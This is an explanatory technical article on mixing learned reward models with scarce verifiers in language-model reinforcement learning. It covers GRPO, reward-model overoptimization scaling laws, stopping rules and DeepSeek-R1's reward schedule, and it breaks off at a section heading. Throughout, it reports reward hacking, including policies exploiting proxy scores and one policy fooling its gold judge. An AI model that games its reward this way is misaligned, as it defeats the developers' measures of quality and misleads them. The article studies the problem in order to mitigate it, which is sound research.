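# Mixing learned rewards with scarce verification during reinforcement learning

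## A learned reward, a verifier, and the ways of mixing them

Reinforcement learning trains a model by grading what it produces. Developers of large language models use it late in training, once a model can already write fluent text and follow instructions. The model answers a prompt, a grader turns the answer into a number called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make answers with high rewards more likely. The grader may be a reward model, which is a second neural network that learns from human or AI judgements and can then score any answer in a single run. It may instead be a verifier, which checks the answer against the truth, such as unit tests for a program, an exact match for a sum, or a proof checker for a theorem. Reward models take little compute to run, but a model in training can learn to get high rewards from them for bad answers. Verifiers are far more reliable,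 but many tasks have none, and a verifier can be slow, expensive or uninformative. A developer who has both must decide how to combine them over a training run.

### From a reward to an update

The model being trained is called the policy. Given a prompt $x$, it assigns a probability $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ to every possible answer $y$, where $\theta$ denotes the model's weights. A language model usually gets one prompt, writes one complete answer (a rollout) and receives one reward for the whole answer. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, contrasts this with the textbook setting, in which a thermostat, say, switches a heater on, detects that the room has warmed, and acts again.

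Training aims to raise the average reward. The difficulty is that a unit test has no slope: nothing in it tells the algorithm which way to nudge the weights. Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, derive the standard way round this, which differentiates the policy's probabilities and leaves the reward alone:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[\, r(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \,\right]$$

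The update raises the log-probability of each sampled answer in proportion to its reward. Subtracting a baseline $b$ from every reward can make the update much less noisy. It leaves the average update unchanged as long as $b$ does not depend on the answer, because the probabilities sum to one and the extra terms cancel. If one answer earns 0.7 and another 0.8, the raw rewards push both log-probabilities up. With a baseline of 0.75, the update pushes the first answer's log-probability down and the second's up. The difference $r - b$, called the advantage, sets the direction and size of the push.

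Training on a learned reward usually includes subtracting a penalty of $\beta$ times the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy has moved from a reference policy (typically the model before this stage of training). A large $\beta$ keeps the policy close to the reference.

### How a reward model learns from comparisons

The usual training data are comparisons. In the recipe behind OpenAI's early instruction-following models, as Wang and colleagues describe it, labellers rank between four and nine answers to the same prompt, and the developers break each ranking into pairs. The reward model is typically a language model with a small extra layer that outputs one number, $r_\phi(x,y)$. What connects these numbers to the pairs is the Bradley-Terry model, an old statistical model of paired comparisons. It gives the probability that a judge prefers the chosen answer $y_c$ to the rejected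 answer $y_r$ as

$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \frac{e^{r_\phi(x,y_c)}}{e^{r_\phi(x,y_c)} + e^{r_\phi(x,y_r)}} = \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_c) - r_\phi(x,y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

and training minimizes the negative logarithm of that probability, averaged over the pairs:

$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_c) - r_\phi(x,y_r)\big)\right]$$

If the chosen answer scores 2 and the rejected one 1, the predicted probability is 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. If the scores are swapped, the loss rises to 1.31, and the training step moves the scores back toward the labellers' order.

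The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding ten to every score changes nothing. A score of 3 means that a judge would probably prefer the answer to one with a score of 2, not that the answer is right. This matters when someone adds such a score to a verifier's 0 or 1. The judgements are also noisy. In an Anthropic study that Wang and colleagues summarize, researchers and crowdworkers agreed on only about 63 percent of comparisons. A process reward model is a variant that scores each step of a solution instead of the finished answer.

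### What a verifier does

*Hybrid Reinforcement* (Tao, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) defines a verifier as a deterministic function that returns 1 if an answer is equivalent to a reference answer and 0 otherwise. For a maths problem, the verifier typically parses the model's solution into a number or symbolic expression, simplifies it, and compares it with the reference. Practitioners call training on such checks reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Some papers also use "verifier" for a network that predicts whether an answer is correct. Such a network is a reward model, since it can make errors that a policy can learn to exploit.

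### How GRPO turns rewards into advantages

An algorithm still has to choose the baseline. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the older standard, trains another large network to predict the reward of each attempt. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, introduced a cheaper method in *DeepSeekMath* (2024): group relative policy optimization, or GRPO. It samples a group of $G$ answers to the same prompt, scores them all, and gives each answer the advantage

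$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Every token of the answer then receives the same advantage. Clipping limits how far the update can move a token's probability in a single step, commonly to about 20 percent. Because all the answers in a group respond to the same prompt, the group mean accounts for that prompt's difficulty.

The table shows groups of four answers. The first row, with two right and two wrong, is the example Verma (2026) uses to introduce the method in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*.

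| Grader | Rewards | Mean | Spread | Advantages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier, two answers pass | 1, 0, 0, 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1, −1, −1, +1 |
| Verifier, one passes | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.25 | 0.43 | +1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 |
| Verifier, all fail | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | no update |
| Reward model, same four failures | 0.2, 0.5, 0.3, 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.16 | −1.26, +0.63, −0.63, +1.26 |

(The spread here divides by $G$. Some implementations divide by $G-1$, which shrinks the advantages a little.)

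When all four answers fail or all four succeed, each reward equals the mean and the spread is zero, so the formula gives zero divided by zero. Standard implementations set the advantage to zero, as *SCOPE-RL* (2026) notes, and the reward then has no effect on the policy. If the policy solves a prompt with probability $p$ and the attempts are independent, the chance that all $G$ answers fail or all succeed is $p^G + (1-p)^G$. *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO* (2026) uses this expression to show how very hard and very easy prompts waste computation. For groups of eight, the chance is under 1 percent at $p = 0.5$ and 66 percent at $p = 0.05$.

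The learned score in the bottom row is useful because it ranks the four failures and so produces an update. But GRPO divides by the spread of the scores, so a difference that is pure noise can move the policy as much as a real one. If the reward model had scored the same answers 0.502, 0.505, 0.503 and 0.506, the advantages would have been identical.

### Where each signal falls short

The learned reward is dense: almost every answer gets its own score, and almost every group produces an update. But it is a proxy reward, an easily obtained signal that training optimizes in place of the true goal, and the two can diverge. A reward model learns from comparisons of answers that an earlier model wrote. Training then moves the policy towards whatever scores highest, which may be a kind of answer that no labeller ever compared. Exploitation, or reward hacking, means raising the proxy in ways that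 do not raise true quality. Overoptimization is the stage at which the proxy still rises while the gold reward, the trusted measure of quality in an experiment, falls. Controlled experiments have measured this directly.

Adding a verifier to the reward does not rule this out. In *G3PO*, Pronesti, Miculescu and colleagues (2026) trained a policy with GRPO on the plain sum of a verifier's verdict and a process reward model's score, then kept going for three times the usual number of steps. Between the end of the normal run and the end of the long one, the mean learned score rose from 0.65 to 0.91 and the average answer grew from 410 to 981 tokens, while accuracy on competition maths problems fell from 76.4 to 74.8 percent. The loss in accuracy is small, but the higher learned score brought no improvement, even though the verifier had half the weight throughout.

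Verifiers have different problems, the most obvious being the all-fail group. Such groups can make up an entire run. Verma describes a task so far beyond the starting model that the reward stayed at exactly zero for 156 steps. In the training runs of *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026), 85 percent of groups carried no gradient at the worst point. A model can sometimes still learn when reward is sparse. Verma nearly stopped another run, which trained a 32-billion-parameter model on hard competition maths, because 70 percent of its steps showed zero reward, but then found that the model was learning steadily from the rest.

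Many qualities that users care about, such as tone or helpfulness, have no check. Others can be checked, but someone must write the tests, supply the reference answer or run the slow simulation. Verifiers also make mistakes, mostly by rejecting correct answers. In an example from *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025), a rule that compares text may reject "3 hours" when the reference is "180 minutes". *Checking the Checkers* (2026) cites an audit in which 38.5 percent of 226,000 rejected answers were correct.

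### An honest answer and an exploiting answer

A toy case with two answers shows the conflict. The honest answer has a proxy reward of 0.6 and a true value of 1. The exploiting answer, such as a long, confident solution that ends in the wrong number, has a proxy reward of 1 and a true value of 0. If the policy gives the exploiting answer with probability $q$, the average proxy reward is $0.6 + 0.4q$ and the average true value is $1 - q$, so any change to the policy that raises the average proxy reward lowers the average true value.

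The damage starts slowly, so someone watching the early part of the run would see very little of it. If a single adjustable number controls the odds between the two answers, the slope of the proxy reward with respect to that number is $0.4\,q(1-q)$. The slope is 0.004 when the policy exploits once in a hundred answers and 0.1, or 25 times steeper, when it exploits half the time.

The KL penalty limits how far the drift goes. For an objective of average reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence, the best policy multiplies the reference policy's odds of exploiting by $e^{0.4/\beta}$. Starting from 1 percent, exploitation settles at about 36 percent when $\beta$ is 0.1 and about 97 percent when $\beta$ is 0.05. The penalty doesn't depend on which answer is honest, so it discourages movement away from the reference policy equally in good and bad directions.

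In a GRPO group of two, with one answer of each kind, the proxy rewards give the honest answer an advantage of −1 and the exploiting answer +1. The verifier's rewards swap these advantages.

### Four choices in a mixed run

Anyone who mixes a learned reward with a verifier has to decide how to combine them, how the mix changes during training, which answers to verify, and whether to update the learned reward as the policy changes.

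The obvious way to combine the two signals is a weighted sum, with weight $w$ on the verifier and $1-w$ on the reward model. In the toy case, the honest answer then earns $0.6 + 0.4w$ and the exploiting answer earns $1 - w$, so the honest one wins once $w$ exceeds 2/7, or about 0.29. Under GRPO, only the ranking matters in the group of two, so a weight of 0.28 pushes fully towards exploitation and a weight of 0.30 pushes fully away from it. Pronesti and colleagues point out that when the learned score can lie anywhere between 0 and 1, the weight must exceed 0.5 to guarantee that every correct answer outranks every incorrect one. Rescaling each signal separately before adding them does not guarantee this. In the group of two, the advantages of −1 and +1 cancel, leaving no push towards either answer.

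G3PO replaces the weighted sum with a ranking. It orders the answers in a group by the verifier's verdict, uses the learned score only to break ties, and spaces the advantages evenly between +2 and −2. On seven maths benchmarks, a 7-billion-parameter model averaged 42.1 percent after training with G3PO, compared with 37.4 percent with the verifier alone and 36.4 percent with the learned score alone. Weighted sums of the two averaged 36.0, 37.5 and 39.5 percent with verifier weights of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8.

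Pronesti and colleagues credit the gain to the verifier's strict priority, but that can't be the whole explanation. A weight of 0.8 already puts every correct answer above every incorrect one and otherwise orders answers by learned score, exactly as G3PO does. The two runs differ in how the advantages are spaced, and because each maths result comes from a single random seed, some of the gap may be luck. G3PO did hold up better when training ran three times as long, with the learned score rising only from 0.64 to 0.77 and accuracy falling by half a point. Its designers acknowledge two weaknesses. If the verifier wrongly rejects a correct answer, that answer ranks below everything the verifier accepted, however high its learned score. And when every answer in a group fails or every answer passes, the learned score alone drives the update, so the policy can still learn to exploit it.

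The weights can change during training under any of the combining rules. The all-fail group is a reason to rely on the learned score early, when the policy seldom succeeds, and to move to the verifier once it succeeds more often. The toy case also suggests a reason for the opposite order, because exploitation takes time to build up and a learned score added only near the end has few steps to do harm. Which order is better presumably depends on how often the untrained policy passes the verifier and how quickly it finds the exploiting answer during training.

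When checks are limited, the developer also picks the verification rate, the share of answers that get one. Suppose a random share $v$ of answers has its learned score replaced by the truth. On average the honest answer earns $v + 0.6(1-v)$ and the exploiting answer earns $1 - v$. These are the same expressions as for the weighted sum, so before any rescaling, randomly checking 29 percent of answers has the same average effect as a weight of 0.29. Checking only high-scoring answers can take far fewer checks. If only exploiting answers score above 0.9, verifying a little over 40 percent of the answers in that range is enough to make honest answers earn more on average. While the policy exploits once in a hundred answers, that requires less than one check per two hundred answers. Real learned scores don't separate the two kinds so neatly, so some of the checks go to excellent honest answers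 in the same range.

The remaining choice is whether to update the reward model as the policy changes. *DeepSeekMath* warns that an old reward model may no longer be able to supervise the current policy. Its remedy was to sample new answers from the policy, continue training the reward model on them with 10 percent of the older data mixed in, reset the reference policy to the current one, and resume training the policy. Two rounds of this improved results on two benchmarks, with most of the gain in the first round. The reward model's labels came from checking final answers, so each refresh trained it on newly verified results. In the toy case, a refresh would present the honest answer as chosen and the exploiting answer as rejected. The old scores, 0.6 for the honest answer and 1 for the exploiting one, give that pair a predicted probability of only 0.40 and a loss of 0.91. Training on the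 pair lowers the exploiting answer's score relative to the honest one's, but this can happen only after the policy has produced the exploiting answer and someone has checked it and found it wrong.

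## Training on a learned reward alone: the 2022 overoptimization experiment

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, trained policies on learned rewards alone and measured true quality throughout. Quality rose at first, then fell as training continued well past the peak. This result is a baseline for every mixing scheme, because a scheme that does no better than stopping at the peak gains nothing from its verifier.

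### A reward model in place of people

Human labels were too expensive for this experiment because fitting a curve takes many measurements of small differences, and each measurement would have needed new human judgements. A gold reward model with 6 billion parameters, taken from OpenAI's early instruction-following project InstructGPT, therefore replaced the human labelers. It scored both answers in each of 100,000 pairs, and the higher-scoring answer became the preferred one.

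Gao and colleagues held out 10 percent of the comparisons for validation and used the other 90,000 to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then used PPO to train a 1.2-billion-parameter policy from the GPT-3 family against one proxy at a time, usually without a KL penalty. The gold model scored the policy's answers during training, but they never used those scores to train the policy. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) explains that the gold model is much larger than the proxies to reflect that human preferences are too complex for a real reward model to capture fully.

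The experiment leaves out errors in human judgement. Human labellers sometimes prefer an answer that only looks right, and a policy can also exploit that, but the experiment treats the gold model's scores as the truth.

The experiment also covered best-of-$n$ selection, which samples $n$ answers from the policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, without changing any weights. One prompt was a riddle about what is full of holes but still holds water. With $n = 10$, a small proxy selected "A sponge", which had a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. With $n = 100$, it selected a muddled answer about a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. With $n = 30{,}000$, it selected an answer about potholes, and the gold score rose to 0.55. Results for single questions are this erratic, and the smooth curves appear only in averages over many questions.

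### Where the gold reward peaks

The laws use $d$, the square root of the KL divergence between the trained policy and the initial one. They set the initial policy's average gold reward to zero. For best-of-$n$ selection and for reinforcement learning, the average gold reward follows

$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

where $\log$ is the natural logarithm and each method has its own $\alpha$ and $\beta$. Roughly, $\alpha$ describes how fast the gold reward rises at first and $\beta$ how quickly the proxy stops being a good guide.

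Gao and colleagues found these formulas by trial and error, so it matters that the first one predicted new results. They chose it using data up to $n = 1{,}000$ (a KL of about 6), and its predictions then matched the results up to $n = 60{,}000$ (a KL of about 10). The second formula has an infinite slope at $d = 0$, so it can't be right for a policy that has barely moved from its starting point.

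The peak is where the slope is zero. For best-of-$n$, the slope is $\alpha - 2\beta d$, which gives $d^* = \alpha/2\beta$ and a gold reward of $\alpha^2/4\beta$. (A caption in the paper labels $\alpha/2\beta$ as the maximum score, but it is the distance at which the maximum occurs.) For reinforcement learning,

$$\frac{dR_{\text{RL}}}{dd} = \alpha - \beta - \beta \log d = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad d^* = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}, \qquad R^* = \beta d^*$$

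If $\alpha/\beta = 3$, the peak comes at $d^* = e^2 \approx 7.4$, or a KL of $e^4 \approx 55$.

The ratio is in an exponent, so small errors in it move the predicted peak far. A ratio of 2.5 puts the peak at a KL of 20, and a ratio of 3.5 puts it at 148. Missing the peak loses less gold reward than that range suggests, because the curve is fairly flat near the top. Substituting $d = x d^*$ into the second law gives a gold reward of $x(1 - \log x)$ times the maximum, whatever the coefficients.

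| Distance $d$, as a multiple of the peak distance | KL if $\alpha/\beta = 3$ | Share of the maximum gold gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 3.4 | 60% |
| 0.5 | 14 | 85% |
| 1 | 55 | 100% |
| 1.5 | 123 | 89% |
| 2 | 218 | 61% |
| 2.72 | 403 | 0% |

Without a penalty, KL grew roughly as the square of the number of training steps, so $d$ grew roughly in proportion to the steps. Stopping after half the ideal number of steps therefore loses about 15 percent of the gain, while running for twice the ideal number loses 39 percent. Stopping early is therefore safer when a developer is unsure where the peak lies.

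### What moves the peak

In the reinforcement learning runs, $\alpha$ was about the same for every proxy size, while $\beta$ fell smoothly as the proxy grew. The location of the peak is sensitive to $\beta$. If $\alpha/\beta$ starts at 3, cutting $\beta$ by 10 percent nearly doubles the KL at the peak, from 55 to 106. Under the same law, splitting a run into $k$ equal stretches and retraining the proxy for each would add $\beta d \log k$ to the final gold reward if $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stayed the same.

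More preference data also helped, though less predictably. Below about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were barely better than chance. Repeating the same comparisons four times did not improve the gold reward, but using four times as many different comparisons improved it substantially. Policy size mattered surprisingly little. A 6-billion-parameter policy started out better and gained less than the 1.2-billion-parameter one, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL.

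Why does the gold reward fall at all, instead of levelling off? Noise in the proxy is not enough to explain it. Suppose that the proxy score is the gold reward plus independent noise, both normally distributed. Picking high scores then partly picks lucky noise, and the expected gold gain is the proxy gain multiplied by

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{gold})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{gold}) + \mathrm{Var}(\text{noise})}$$

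With equal variances, half of the apparent improvement is real, so true quality should still rise as the proxy score rises. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in true quality mainly to answers unlike any in the proxy's training data. For example, if ordinary answers tend to be better when they are longer, the proxy may keep rewarding length where it no longer helps.

The same curve appears in newer systems. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used gpt-oss-120b as the gold judge and trained judges of 1.7 to 14 billion parameters on its scores. When these judges gave a score without reasoning first, every policy eventually exploited its judge. Larger judges delayed the fall in the gold score and raised its peak. With the better-trained judges that did reason first, the gold score kept rising, but inspection of the answers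 showed that at least one policy had learned to fool the gold judge as well, so a rising gold score is good evidence of improvement only if the gold judge is reliable.

Overoptimization also occurs without a separate reward model. Direct alignment methods, such as direct preference optimization, train the policy directly on the comparisons, and an answer's implicit reward is how much more likely it has become relative to the reference policy. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) tested three such methods on summarizing Reddit posts, with GPT-4 judging the results. Win rates rose and then fell as KL grew. In the runs with the loosest limits on KL, they peaked after about a quarter of one pass through the data.

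The reinforcement learning formula fitted these win rates with half the error of a quadratic in KL. A quadratic in $d$, which is the best-of-$n$ formula apart from a constant, did about as well as the reinforcement learning formula. Formulas that fit the same points can give different predictions for the rest of a run, so a good fit halfway through doesn't establish where the win rate will peak.

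### What a KL penalty changes

Gao and colleagues also varied the strength of the KL penalty, with a policy and a proxy of 1.2 billion parameters each. At any given KL, the gold reward was the same with or without the penalty. The penalty made the policy settle at a smaller KL, much as stopping early would. It also raised the proxy score at a given KL, which widened the gap between the proxy and gold scores. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be especially sensitive to training settings. Liu and colleagues got much the same result four years later, when penalty weights from 0.001 to 0.1 all led to similar exploitation of their largest non-reasoning judge.

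In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, however, the penalty seems to have done more than end the run sooner. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model to follow instructions and got a win rate of 44.2 percent without a penalty and 52.8 percent with a tuned one, using early stopping in both runs.

On a summarization task with a gold reward model, they also reset the reference policy to the current policy at regular intervals. This gave more gold reward at a given KL than any fixed penalty weight they tried. They argue that long training between resets leads the policy to settle where small changes to an answer barely change its score, and that the proxy is more accurate there.

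A penalty can also reduce accuracy. In one experiment in *Wrong the Same Way* (2026), the verifier accepted some wrong answers, and raising the penalty weight to 0.3 cut accuracy from 0.978 to 0.821. The penalty pulled the policy back towards the initial model's mix of right and wrong answers, which training had been improving. So a fixed penalty mostly determines where on the curve a run ends, and whether it also raises the curve depends on the setup.

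### How much divergence the preference data can support

The 2022 experiment never produced a clean law for the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive one from a simple model in which every possible answer has an independent, normally distributed gold reward with standard deviation $\sigma$. Two limits apply:

- A policy that moves by a KL of $K$ can gain at most $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$ in average gold reward.
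- $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ different answers and reveal nothing about the rest. The best of $N$ normal draws lies on average no more than $\sigma\sqrt{2\log N}$ above the mean, which caps what the data can teach.

If a fraction $p$ of answers is relevant to any one prompt, the gain $\Delta$ satisfies

$$\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

The KL budget should therefore grow in proportion to $\log M$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons. A smaller budget leaves some of the data's value unused, and a larger one risks overoptimization. Labelling has steeply diminishing returns, since going from 600 comparisons to 300,000, or 500 times the data, only roughly doubles $\log M$, from 6.4 to 12.6. That supports about twice the KL and 1.4 times the gain.

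Aouad and colleagues tested this over the same range, with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. For the smallest proxy, $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2 percent of the variation in the peak gold reward, compared with 80.3 percent for $\sqrt{M}$ and 57.1 percent for $M$. Plain $\log M$ explained 99.0 percent, so the diminishing returns are better established than the exact formula.

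The law doesn't determine the KL limit for a training run, because these experiments only selected or reweighted answers from a fixed model. Reinforcement learning uses far more KL for the same gain, and how much more depends on the algorithm. The bound also levels off instead of falling because it describes the best possible use of the comparisons, but continued optimization against one flawed proxy can still make a policy worse.

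### Using the peak as a switching time

A developer with a scarce verifier might train on the learned reward up to the peak of the gold curve and then switch to the verifier. Finding that peak also requires verification. The gold curve took almost no effort to plot in the experiment, but each point on it would take a batch of verified answers in a real run.

One way to save scarce verification is to reuse a KL threshold from an earlier run, but it may not carry over. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a legal-reasoning model whose accuracy on 84 test questions fell from 50 to 33 percent between steps 15 and 45, while the logged KL stayed below 0.01. Training software often reports KL per token instead of per answer, which may explain part of the difference between that figure and a peak at a KL of 55, but probably not all of it. A pilot run with a smaller policy is more promising, since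 the two policy sizes in the 2022 experiment peaked at nearly the same KL, though two sizes are limited evidence. The pilot would need the same reward model and training settings.

The proxy score can't reliably show when to stop training, because it can keep rising after true performance peaks. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) argues that a stopping rule for prompt optimization needs a protected source of evidence about quality. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *EvalStop*, propose such a rule, which evaluates the policy at regular intervals on a trusted test, stops training after two consecutive falls, and keeps the best checkpoint. They tested it on simulated training runs, 60 percent of which overoptimized.

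| Stopping rule | Overoptimizing runs stopped | Healthy runs stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Two falls in a row on a trusted test | 99.3% | 1.5% |
| Training loss levels off | 38.3% | 24.7% |
| Fixed point, halfway through the run | 100% | 64.5% |

These numbers probably overstate how well the rule works, because the healthy runs in the simulation kept improving to the end. The default interval of 15 percent of a run allows roughly six evaluations. If quality has levelled off and the test scores differ only by chance, there is a 52 percent chance that six evaluations will include two falls in a row, however small the noise. Stopping a flat run does little damage, but a developer could easily mistake the alarm for a sign of exploitation. More frequent tests catch a real fall sooner but use more ground truth. In the simulation, testing every 5 percent of the run saved 24 percent of the planned computation,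 and testing every 30 percent saved less than 1 percent.

Some warning signs need no labels during the run. Ackermann and colleagues saw the size of the policy's gradient rise as exploitation began, though they caution that a policy could also settle on a broad region of wrong answers without such a rise. In *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025) count the answers whose representations inside a specially trained reward model lie unusually far from those of answers the policy gave before reinforcement learning. Signs like these could help a developer decide when to use scarce verified answers for a proper test.

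*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) presents a stopping method that guarantees training ends before the true reward can fall. It requires someone to establish a bound on how far the proxy diverges from the true reward, measured as the angle between them. Because the method is designed for the worst case, it may stop training while the true reward is still rising.

A developer who could see the peak might still do better to switch to verified training before reaching it. At distance $d$, training on the learned reward raises the gold reward by $\beta\log(d^*/d)$ per unit of distance, which shrinks to zero at the peak. If verified training would add more per unit near the peak, the better time to switch is when the two rates are equal. No run in the 2022 experiment changed its reward partway through, so the experiment doesn't show the rate for verified training or how quickly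 a verifier would undo habits the policy had learned from the learned reward. DeepSeek saw reward hacking when it trained R1 for longer on a learned preference reward. It used the opposite order, adding that reward only near the end.

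## DeepSeek-R1: a learned reward only in the last 400 steps

DeepSeek-R1 is a language model that writes out long reasoning before it answers. DeepSeek released it in January 2025, after training it mostly on tasks with checkable answers. The company added learned preference rewards only for the last 400 steps of reinforcement learning. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes this schedule in detail but gives little evidence for choosing 400 steps.

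### The rewards at each stage

DeepSeek first trained an experimental model, R1-Zero, by applying GRPO directly to a base model, which had learned only to continue text. The reward was an equally weighted sum of two rule-based terms. The accuracy term compared the final answer with a reference or ran the model's code on test cases, and the format term checked that the reasoning was inside the right tags. Over 10,400 steps, R1-Zero's score on AIME 2024, a US high-school maths competition, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent.

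DeepSeek did not use neural reward models for reasoning tasks because it had found that policies exploit them in large-scale training, and because retraining them takes a lot of computation and complicates the pipeline. (*DeepSeekMath*, a year earlier, had retrained its reward model.) Relying on rules restricted what the model could practise. For example, DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because their correctness is hard to determine.

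R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese, and the model was weak at writing and open-ended questions. DeepSeek therefore trained R1 in stages, with intermediate checkpoints called Dev1, Dev2 and Dev3.

| Stage | Training signal | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Thousands of examples of readable reasoning | Dev1 |
| First reinforcement learning stage | Rule-based rewards, plus a reward for reasoning in one language | Dev2 |
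| Fine-tuning | About 600,000 reasoning answers and 200,000 others | Dev3 |
| Second reinforcement learning stage, first 1,300 steps | Rule-based and language rewards | |
| Second reinforcement learning stage, last 400 steps | The same, plus general prompts with learned rewards | R1 |

DeepSeek made limited use of a learned judge before the last 400 steps. Most of the 600,000 reasoning answers came from the model after its first reinforcement learning stage, and DeepSeek kept only the correct ones. Where rules could not grade an answer, its chat model DeepSeek-V3 compared the answer with a reference. This judge filtered a fixed collection of answers, so the policy could not adapt to its scores step by step.

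### Two reward models for the general prompts

DeepSeek trained the helpfulness reward model on 66,000 pairs of answers to non-reasoning questions. DeepSeek-V3 judged each pair four times, with the answers in random order and with instructions to write its own answer first. DeepSeek averaged the four verdicts and kept only pairs whose scores differed by more than 1. It also made sure that chosen and rejected answers had similar lengths overall, so that the reward model could not simply learn to prefer long ones.

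DeepSeek trained the safety reward model on 106,000 prompts with answers labelled safe or unsafe. The model classifies one answer at a time instead of comparing two, and it evaluates the whole response, including the reasoning. The helpfulness model evaluates only the final summary, because DeepSeek hoped to avoid interfering with the reasoning process.

The paper writes the reward for a batch as a sum:

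$$R = R_{\text{reasoning}} + R_{\text{general}} + R_{\text{language}}$$

Here $R_{\text{reasoning}}$ is the accuracy term plus the format term, $R_{\text{general}}$ is a reward model's score plus the format term, and $R_{\text{language}}$ is the share of words in the reasoning that are in the target language.

The verifier and the reward model mostly score different prompts, although the reward appears to be a weighted sum of the two. A maths problem gets the accuracy term and no preference score, while a request for a poem, which has no reference answer, gets a preference score. DeepSeek was therefore mixing types of prompts as much as types of rewards.

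First, a verifier cannot correct the reward model's score on a given answer. If the policy learns a style of poem that the helpfulness model scores too highly, no accuracy term lowers the reward for it. The verified prompts in the same batch can help only indirectly, by continuing to train the shared weights on reasoning.

The second concerns the weight of each signal. GRPO divides rewards by their spread within each group, so a group of poems and a group of maths solutions affect the update about equally, whatever scale their scores are on. The share of general prompts in the batch therefore acts as the learned reward's weight, but DeepSeek does not give that share. The learned reward's influence is probably somewhat larger than its share of prompts, because when all sixteen answers in a maths group are correct, only the language and format terms can still provide a training signal.

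The policy was trained on few general prompts. The first reinforcement learning stage used 32 prompts per step, with 16 answers to each. If the second stage kept that batch size, the last 400 steps covered at most 12,800 of the roughly 78,000 general prompts in the training set. The KL penalty probably did little to limit exploitation, since its weight was only 0.001 and DeepSeek reset the reference policy to the current one every 400 steps.

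### The reward rises while Codeforces performance falls

DeepSeek's evidence for stopping early is one plot in the paper's supplement. During training with the helpfulness reward model, the reward trends upwards while performance on Codeforces, a programming contest site, declines. DeepSeek calls this reward hacking and attributes it to systematic biases in the reward model.

The plot shows that the learned reward was a bad guide to coding ability, but it's less clear that the policy was exploiting the reward model. The helpfulness model was trained on non-reasoning questions, while Codeforces measures coding. A policy could get better at writing emails and poems and still lose coding skill, because training on one task can make a model worse at another. Human ratings of the general answers would help separate this kind of forgetting from exploitation. As the reward rises, the ratings should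 keep improving if the policy is only forgetting how to code, but stall or fall if it is exploiting the reward model. Coding ability drops either way, but more coding prompts would help against forgetting and would not fix a flawed reward model.

The scores of the intermediate checkpoints show the results of the whole pipeline. AlpacaEval and ArenaHard use an AI judge to compare a model's answers with another model's, IFEval tests whether a model follows checkable instructions such as length limits, and LiveCodeBench contains programming contest problems.

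| Benchmark | Dev1 | Dev2 | Dev3 | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 50.1 | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 |
| ArenaHard | 77.0 | 73.2 | 75.6 | 92.3 |
| IFEval | 71.7 | 72.0 | 78.1 | 83.3 |
| Codeforces rating | 1534 | 1687 | 1746 | 2029 |
| LiveCodeBench | 57.5 | 63.5 | 64.6 | 65.9 |
| AIME 2024 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |

Between Dev3 and R1, no result in the table got worse, and the two preference benchmarks, AlpacaEval and ArenaHard, rose by 25.5 and 16.7 points. The learned rewards probably caused most of that rise, since the first reinforcement learning stage, which had no preference reward, raised AlpacaEval by only 5.7 points and lowered ArenaHard by 3.8.

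The Codeforces gain is harder to interpret. The change from Dev3 to R1 spans all 1,700 steps, and DeepSeek gives no scores for step 1,300, when it added the learned rewards. The reported scores would be the same if the rating had reached 2,100 by then and fallen to 2,029 by the end.

The ArenaHard gain probably also overstates the improvement. DeepSeek-V3 judged the preference pairs using ArenaHard's own prompt format, so the reward model had learned something close to what the benchmark measures, although the benchmark used a different judge, GPT-4 Turbo. Chatbot Arena, where people vote between anonymous answers, provides better evidence. A week after its release, R1 tied for first place in Chatbot Arena's style-adjusted ranking. This makes it unlikely that the preference gains came mostly from exploiting the reward model, though Dev3 has no Chatbot Arena score for comparison.

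### Late and brief are separate choices

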